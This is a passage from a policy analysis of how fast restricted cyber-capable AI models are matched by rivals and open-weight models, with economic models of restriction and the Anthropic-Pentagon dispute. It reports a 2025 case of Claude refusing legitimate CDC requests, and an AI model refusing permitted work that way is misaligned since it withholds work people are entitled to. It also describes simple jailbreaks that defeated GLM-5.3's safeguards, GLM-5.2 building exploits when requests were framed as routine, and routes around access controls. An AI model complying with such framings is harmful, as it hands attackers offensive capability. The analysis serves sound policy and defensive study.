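OpenAI was the first to catch up with Anthropic. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by 23 June a new version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That was 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two weeks after it launched Mythos 5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed it.

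| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Vetted users | First to complete The Last Ones |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Public, hosted | Large jump, but behind Mythos Preview at building exploits |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, open weights | Level with Opus 4.6, from February |
| By 23 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, new version | Vetted users | Ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
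| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Public, hosted; weights on 27 July | Completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Selected partners; weights two weeks later | Ahead of Fable 5 on CyberGym |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public, hosted; weights in November | Level with Mythos 5 on three new simulations |

It is hard to say exactly when an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's researchers think one had by September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Lambert (2026) is much less worried about open weights, but agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold.

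Other results are less clear. Counting Barry's lag back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives a date in January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was a record for an openly available model, but it never completed the other 10.

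Attackers could download an equivalent of Mythos Preview just under five months after its announcement if GLM-5.3 counts as a match, or after about seven months if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Both are sooner than the old trend implied. On that trend, typical closed models should have taken until November to catch up with a model that was seven months ahead in April, and open-weight models should have needed another four to seven months. Followers seem to have sped up too, and the restriction seems to have gained less time than the size of the jump suggested, although the indexes and simulations measure somewhat different things.

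Meanwhile, the best closed models kept improving. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulation, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. But an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit a flaw that Mythos Preview could have exploited in April. In September, when Anthropic said comparable models had arrived, its dashboard listed only 421 patched flaws in open-source software.

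### Routes to a substitute

Commey treats the routes to a substitute as parallel, so a user gets the capability as soon as any one of them succeeds. Blocking one route may therefore delay the user only slightly if another is nearly as fast.

The evidence best supports independent development. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. Z.ai's special training for GLM-5.3 suggests that a Chinese company can also improve this skill deliberately, though it doesn't rule out some copying.

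Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, probably helps developers catch up, but it is hard to say how much. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why the model was strong at programming and weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. If that is right, safeguards on a hosted model slow the spread of hacking skills as well as their misuse.

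The explanation is plausible, but the tests don't establish it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Kimi K3 came out, so its outputs could have affected only the later stages of K3's training. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 within months, although the public still couldn't use Mythos 5 for hacking. Moonshot may have trained hacking skills directly, or they may have emerged as its models got better at programming, as happened at Anthropic.

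A White House memorandum of 23 April said that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. So even if every accusation of distillation is true, distilled models aren't necessarily poor substitutes for the originals.

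Others could match a restricted model almost immediately by stealing it. No such theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a competent thief would keep the theft secret.

Buying access through an intermediary is easier than theft but less durable, because the developer can close the account. There is little public evidence on how often people get restricted models this way, but the unauthorised group that used Mythos Preview in April showed that vetting can fail within weeks of a launch.

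Published weights matter most to people who could never train, distil or steal a leading model. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with selected security partners for two weeks before it released the weights. Fasano and colleagues got round the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, which never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers at CAISI found similar weaknesses in Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. It refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to develop an exploit when CAISI presented the work as an ordinary technical task.

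### From downloading a model to using it

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them to hold the weights. The recommended minimum for running the model is 64 such chips. Anyone could download Kimi K3 on 27 July, but a small hospital or a lone criminal couldn't run it on equipment they were likely to own. For such users, Commey measures time from the point when they have both the weights and the necessary hardware.

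This obstacle didn't last long. Users can rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model. A smaller model may also be good enough. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. That is about a ninth as many as Kimi K3 has, and at one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on a single server with eight H200s. Z.ai published the weights about a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3's, and in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model best at hacking.

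Open-weight models are also cheaper to use than the closed models they match. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

- Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.
- Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

In the second pair, the cost of the same work fell by a factor of about 45 in five months. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so the true costs may differ.

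An attack can also be cheap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws they repaired and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers compromised six recent Firefox releases this way. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Even so, a defender who publishes a fix now has less time to get it installed.

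### Biology compared with hacking

The few comparisons for biology suggest a lag at least as short as the one for hacking. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of laboratory work and its ability to troubleshoot experiments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. AISI estimated that the open-weight models of that period were six to ten months behind closed models at hacking.

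A more recent evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks. CAISI found that the model answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models but far more than American ones, though it scored the answers for detail, not accuracy.

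The near-tie in OpenAI's test may reflect the test as much as the models. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a closed model may have had little room to score higher. A written test also can't show whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory, whereas AISI's simulated networks at least require a model to complete an attack. But if the lag in biology really is a few months or less, restricting one company's model would gain far less time than it usually takes to develop and distribute a vaccine.

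## Whether restriction delays attackers or defenders

The lag between two AI models differs from the delay to a particular attacker or defender. Commey's model treats each group's delay separately. Nobody has measured most of its inputs, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to restrict a given AI model. But it shows which facts that decision depends on, and some of them get little attention in public debate.

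### Three groups of users

Commey divides the people who might use a dangerous model into three groups. Capable attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute when a developer restricts the original. Ordinary defenders, such as software maintainers and small organisations, look for one too, often with less money and skill. Opportunistic attackers don't look for a substitute and attack only when a suitable tool is easy to get, so a restriction stops most of them while the public tools are too weak.

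The first two groups each find substitutes at a constant rate, which Commey calls λS for capable attackers and λD for defenders. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. If there are several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, if theft alone would take two years on average and a rival's release one year, the rates are 0.5 and 1, and they add up to 1.5, for an average wait of eight months.

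The model also discounts later access at a rate ρ. At the baseline value of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today.

Commey then measures how much access each group has under restriction. A group that gets a substitute at time T, and keeps it, has discounted access of e^(−ρT)/ρ. When T follows a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so the group's expected access is:

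A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Under restriction, the discounted value of access is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, for capable attackers and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, for defenders. Immediate access would be worth 1/0.35, or about 2.86, to either group, so restriction reduces that value by 0.77 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. At any discount rate, the value under restriction rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so restriction always leaves more access to the group that finds them faster.

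A policymaker may care more about a particular date. By time t, some of a group will have a substitute anyway, so release adds only q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for capable attackers and 0.95 for defenders. One year on, release has added about 0.43 to attackers and 0.47 to defenders. Before about seven months, it adds more to attackers, because few in either group would have found a substitute yet and the model is slightly more useful for attack. Two officials who accept the same numbers could therefore disagree about who gains more from release if one is planning for the next six months and the other for the next two years.

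Defenders might also be faster than attackers at gaining equivalent capability without the release. If the yearly rate at which a group does so (λ) is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, and the model is equally useful to both, Commey calculates that releasing it after a year adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. For opportunistic attackers λ is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model whenever it happens.

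### When broad release does better than control

Commey first uses a simple version of the model, in which harm grows in proportion to capability, to find out when a developer should stop restricting access. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose that permanently giving capable attackers a model today would cause harm of 100. Because attackers eventually find substitutes, controlled access prevents only a fraction of that harm, ρ/(λS + ρ). At the baseline this is 0.35/1.30, so control prevents harm of about 27. Release also helps defenders and brings wider benefits, but it adds opportunistic misuse and can't be undone. If these other effects come to a net gain of 25, control is slightly better. The two policies are equal when λS is 1.05, which means an average wait of about 11 months for a substitute. If attackers find substitutes faster than that, release is better.

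In general the threshold is ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the share of the attackers' harm that the other effects don't offset (0.75 in the example). The threshold is very sensitive to those effects. If their net gain is 50, release is better when attackers would take less than 2.9 years on average to find substitutes. If the net gain is 10, that limit falls to about four months.

Sometimes there is no threshold. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits of release, control is better however quickly capable attackers find substitutes. If the other net gains exceed 100, release is better even if those attackers never find a substitute. Much of the public debate is about theft and Chinese open weights, but evidence about them can't settle the argument in either case.

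Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Restriction then takes a tool away from defenders without weakening that state. Release is better if its yearly net gain exceeds ρ times the one-time loss from being unable to recall the model. This gain is net of the harm done by opportunistic attackers who would not otherwise have had the model. If ρ is 0.35 and the one-time loss is 100, the net gain must exceed 35 a year.

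### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before capable attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that neither defenders nor attackers have succeeded by time t is e^(−(μ+λS)t), and defenders who are still working finish at rate μ. Adding up their chances of finishing first, from the start of the window to its end, gives:

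P = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders win the race if it has no time limit. The second part lowers that chance because public release ends the race. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λS = 4), and the window before public release lasts one year. The defenders' chance of success is about 0.11, and removing the time limit would hardly raise it.

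Project Glasswing is a rough illustration. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and put Claude Fable 5 on general sale 63 days later. Commey's baseline μ of 2.5 means deployment takes just under five months on average. Suppose attackers need 5.5 months on average, the middle of the four-to-seven-month lag that Britain's AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models. Then λS is about 2.18 and the chance of success is about 0.30. An unlimited window would raise that chance to at most 0.53.

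These figures measure the lag between release dates, not how long attackers go without the capability. An attacker might steal the restricted model in the first week, or might need months after an open-weight release to find the hardware and skill to use the open model.

The other caveat is that Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards and without publishing its weights. In Commey's model, the window closes when a model's weights are published, since capable attackers can then remove the safeguards. If Fable 5's safeguards kept its hacking skills from attackers, the window stayed open after 9 June, and the chance of success would be between 0.30 and 0.53.

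With these numbers, the short window limited defenders more than the attackers' substitutes did. Even if attackers could not get a substitute, defenders' chance of finishing within 63 days would be only 0.35. Doubling the window would raise the chance from the original 0.30 to 0.43, while doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to 0.49. Adding engineers to test and install patches may therefore help more than lengthening the delay.

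The result also depends on the assumption of constant rates, which implies a 17% chance that an attacker finds a substitute in the first month. But if attackers are all waiting for the same open-weight model, nearly all of them would get a substitute on the day it appears. If that day came exactly 5.5 months after the restriction began, defenders with no other deadline would have a 0.68 chance of finishing first, instead of 0.53.

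Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such common shocks. Open weights also reach defenders and attackers on the same day, so the outcome depends on who uses them first. Commey tested this by adding delays between release and use. Immediate release of safeguarded weights did better than the defender-first window only when defenders could start using the weights sooner than capable attackers.

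### A contest without substitutes

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, view defender-first windows more favourably. They model a week-by-week contest over software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for every user to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the defender's patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

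On the estimates that Landolt and colleagues use, an attacker with Mythos Preview has a working exploit after about 7 weeks on average, three weeks before a defender with the same model ships a patch at about 10 weeks. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch comes out first, because an attacker with Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks. These totals are the sums of the average times for each step, where a step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average.

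By the same calculation, if both sides had used GPT-4o, the oldest model compared, the defender would have finished first, in about 35 weeks compared with the attacker's 39. Better models sped up both sides but helped attackers more. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' models matters much more than how good the models are.

They calculate that the best period of early access for defenders to Mythos Preview would have been 24 weeks, and that it would have cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. They repeated the calculation for four successive model releases with varied estimates, and some early access was best in 80% to 95% of the trials.

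Those percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-5.1 simulated the five experts who supplied the estimates, and the trials varied the estimates only as much as those experts disagreed. The length of the window is also sensitive to assumptions. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 if the contest involves one flaw instead of two, and it depends on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues could not get from public data.

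The larger problem is that they assume the attacker keeps using the old model until the developer releases the new one. In 2026 attackers may have been able to download an equivalent of Mythos Preview in under five months, before a 168-day window would have ended. Under Commey's formula, which allows for this, early access still helps defenders, but much less. With the rates used above for Glasswing, a 168-day window has a 0.47 chance of success, compared with 0.68 if attackers can't get a substitute.

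### The simulation and its limits

In Commey's full model, harm rises more than proportionally with the gap in capability. A defender-first window of 1.72 years is the best of the four policies compared at the baseline, narrowly ahead of publishing safeguarded weights at once. That length is close to the two-year limit Commey imposed, so it is not a recommendation. At the baseline rates, a six-month window already gives defenders over 80% of their maximum chance of finishing first. The remaining time mainly postpones opportunistic misuse and the irreversible step of publishing weights.

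Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and repeated the exercise with wider ranges for every input.

| Policy | Best, main ranges | Best, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | about 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges chosen to show how the mechanisms compete, without evidence that all parts of a range are equally likely. The results depend heavily on those ranges. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower, but it was best almost as often as safeguarded open weights when they were wider. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them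 it was practically tied with the next policy.

The level of opportunistic misuse affected the ranking more than the speed at which capable attackers find substitutes. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. For substitution speed, controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. So a developer deciding whether to restrict a model might learn more from estimating how many new attackers the model would create than from estimating how soon a foreign intelligence service could match it.

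The results also depend on how well removable safeguards work. Commey assumes that capable attackers remove them, but that they still deter 62% of opportunistic attackers in the baseline and make legitimate work 13% less effective. The 62% figure may be too high for models such as GLM-5.3, since opportunistic attackers could copy the simple techniques that defeat its safeguards.

### Lessons from disclosing software flaws

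Computer security has used a defender-first window for decades. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced in July 2025 that it was keeping its 90-day deadline (Willis, 2025).

Economic research on disclosure deadlines suggests that a longer window can make defenders slower. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that sets the deadline and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. Vendors typically patch later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the deadline to hurry them. A longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch. Commey, by contrast, assumes that the length of the window doesn't affect the speed of deployment. If defenders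 of AI-discovered flaws also respond to deadlines, a shorter window might protect people almost as well as a long one.

Others questioned whether disclosure helped at all. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) found no good data for the common claim that embarrassment pushes vendors to write safer software. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* reports Rescorla's finding that the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks only very slowly as people find them, which weakens the case for looking for them.

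Anderson's theorem is that, under ideal conditions, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose hiding the code makes every flaw five times harder to find. Attackers then have more trouble finding each flaw, but more flaws remain because testers also found and removed fewer before release, and the two effects cancel out. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions, and he meant the theorem to direct attention to whatever breaks the symmetry, such as slow patching or flaws that resemble one another.

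Private disclosure also depends on attackers not finding the same flaw before it is fixed. Before AI, that was usually a safe assumption. A RAND study estimated the chance that someone else would find a flaw within a year at about 6%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher overall rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

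Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were correct. He said that every day two people now reported the same flaw, which had "never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote on a security mailing list (greg k-h, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The kernel's rules now require people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware (*Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*).

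These accounts don't give a rate to compare with the older 12.7%, and the people filing duplicate reports are not attackers. But attackers can run the same models on the same code, so flaws that public models can find may stay secret for only days. Restricting a stronger model doesn't change that. It protects mainly against flaws that only the stronger model can find and exploits that only it can write.

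*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) reports a result much like Commey's threshold. In Canann's model, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if hackers can easily search for undisclosed flaws. Otherwise, disclosure mostly alerts them to flaws they would not have known about.

### Capable and opportunistic attackers

Bilge and Dumitras provide the best historical evidence for separating the two kinds of attacker in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013). They searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had been circulating before anyone disclosed the flaws they exploited. They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Attackers had used them in secret for 312 days on average, and had used 15 of them against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

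So a few attackers already had the capability and used it sparingly, and disclosure gave it to everyone else. Keeping the flaws secret for longer would not have stopped these attackers, but it would have delayed a much larger number of attacks by others. The Conficker worm was an exception to this pattern, infecting about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

More recent data from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, fit the same pattern. Cybersecurity Dive reports five surges of attacks on a Cisco flaw in the 18 days before its disclosure. The number of sources fell between surges while sessions rose, which GreyNoise took as a sign of "dedicated operators hammering specific targets".

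*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publication affects some attackers more than others. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use published research but not to discover it themselves. Who is in the zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific idea helps strong teams that had not thought of it, while trained weights help people who could not afford to train a model. A model that can carry out an attack by itself would extend the zone to people with hardly any skill, the group Commey calls opportunistic.

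Shevlane and Dafoe also warned against applying the lessons of software disclosure to AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone, but AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publication helps defenders less in AI than in software. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to open models and also lean towards expecting attackers to benefit more.

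Hacking is partly an exception, because its targets are software that someone can patch. The warning applies much more strongly to biology. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so a head start may not help defenders much.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need to know and that nobody has measured:

- **Attackers' substitution time.** This is how long capable attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
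- **Defenders' substitution time.** This includes the cost of a substitute and whether the defender may legally use it.
- **Time from access to protection.** Anthropic's records of Project Glasswing cover patches but not installation.
- **New attackers.** Nobody knows how many people would attack only if a model were public, or how much harm they would do.
- **The value of wider participation.** More defenders might cover programs and languages that a few selected partners miss. How much this adds also depends on whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into an attack or into protection.
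- **Refusals of legitimate work.** This covers how often hosted models refuse defenders, as they refused Hugging Face, and how quickly a provider could lift the block.

Companies that run vetted-access schemes could measure some of these fairly easily among their own members. Measuring them among attackers is much harder, because attackers who find a substitute have good reason to hide it.

Even if the rates were measured perfectly, treating them as fixed would be a problem because restriction may change them. If it pushes users towards channels that nobody audits, as Gomes expects, attackers may find substitutes more easily too.

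Developers' decisions also affect the rates. If a company publishes a model because it expects attackers to get an equivalent from a rival soon, and the rival reasons the same way, each makes the other's prediction come true. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should ignore the chance that someone else will publish, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for developers that can agree on a common rule, but it is harder for a single company to follow, because its restraint may delay defenders while a rival's release gives attackers what they need.

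## Whether a supplier can limit military use of its model

The US Defense Department can find a substitute for a restricted model more easily than most customers, because it buys from several leading developers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build the department AI prototypes for up to $200 million. Anthropic later refused to drop two limits on how the department could use Claude. The department cancelled Anthropic's contracts, and the two have been in court since March 2026. The court records show in unusual detail what a supplier can and can't do to limit a military customer.

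### How the talks broke down

The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

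Claude Gov had looser terms than the commercial product. By January 2026, its terms allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight when a mistake might kill people.

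On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By an account that the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

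Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

Some negotiation continued after that. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation and called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

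### Two designations and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
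| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin's March order also blocked the instructions Trump and Hegseth had posted online. In *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the law firm Wiley reports that the government restored Anthropic's products to its civilian purchasing channels on 3 April. By then the government's lawyers had also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. They told Lin that the Section 3252 designation didn't stop defence contractors from using Claude in their other work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security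 system.

However, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April, during the war with Iran. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. After the ruling, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on new Pentagon contracts.

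In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a hearing and misused Section 3252. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government no longer defended that claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining argument was a loss of trust, which the department linked to Anthropic's statements in the press. Lin did not think that could justify such broad penalties.

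The appeals court reached the opposite result a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas reasoned that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also excused the department for acting without advance notice, because Anthropic had later replied to the evidence and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

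Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract does not meet that standard. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are legally compatible because they apply different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But the judges read the government's motives differently. The majority thought the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Lin relied on the government's claim, in a filing, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the worry, signing the contract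 would not have removed it. The majority's account is still consistent if the refusal itself was the evidence that Anthropic might interfere, but then a company's open refusal would count as a reason to suspect it of acting in secret.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, after the hearing in May, Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* had wrongly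 predicted that the panel would rule against the Pentagon.

The Pentagon won't have to accept Anthropic's limits even if the company wins both cases. Lin's order leaves the department free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic has never disputed. The litigation will settle how severely the government may punish a supplier for refusing its terms, and this matters mainly to the next company that considers refusing.

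### Limits written into a contract

A supplier could limit military use by contract, by training the model to refuse, or by withdrawing the model. Anthropic set its two limits only by contract. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Lin found that Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

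The limits therefore depended on the department keeping its word, and on Anthropic finding out if the department didn't. Anthropic is known to have asked about a particular operation only once. According to press reports in the court record, it raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about the part Anthropic's technology had played in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this made the department doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

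A supplier won't learn of violations unless it asks how its model is being used, but the customer may treat the question as interference.

A term that the supplier can't enforce may still have some effect. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who doubts an order can cite the contract. The department spent months trying to remove two terms that Anthropic couldn't enforce, which suggests that it expected its own people to take them seriously. It may also have objected on principle to any supplier setting terms.

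Nobody outside the government can say whether the department obeyed the limits while they were in force. No violation is known, but this is weak evidence that the department complied, because Anthropic couldn't have detected most violations.

### Limits trained into the model

A model can refuse a request that its supplier can't see, so refusals could in principle enforce limits that a contract cannot. The court record contains one clear example of refusals affecting a government user. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The refusals obstructed legitimate work and ended after the agency complained, when Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to loosen the model for the agency's use.

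Refusals are poorly suited to enforcing the two limits that Anthropic cared about most. At the May hearing, Katsas asked why Anthropic couldn't build the ban on autonomous warfare into Claude. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this wasn't currently possible, because the model would need to detect whether a human was involved in the decision. A request to identify a missile launcher in an image looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or straight to a drone. Surveillance probably poses a similar problem, because a request to match names with addresses doesn't show whether it is one of ten or one of ten million.

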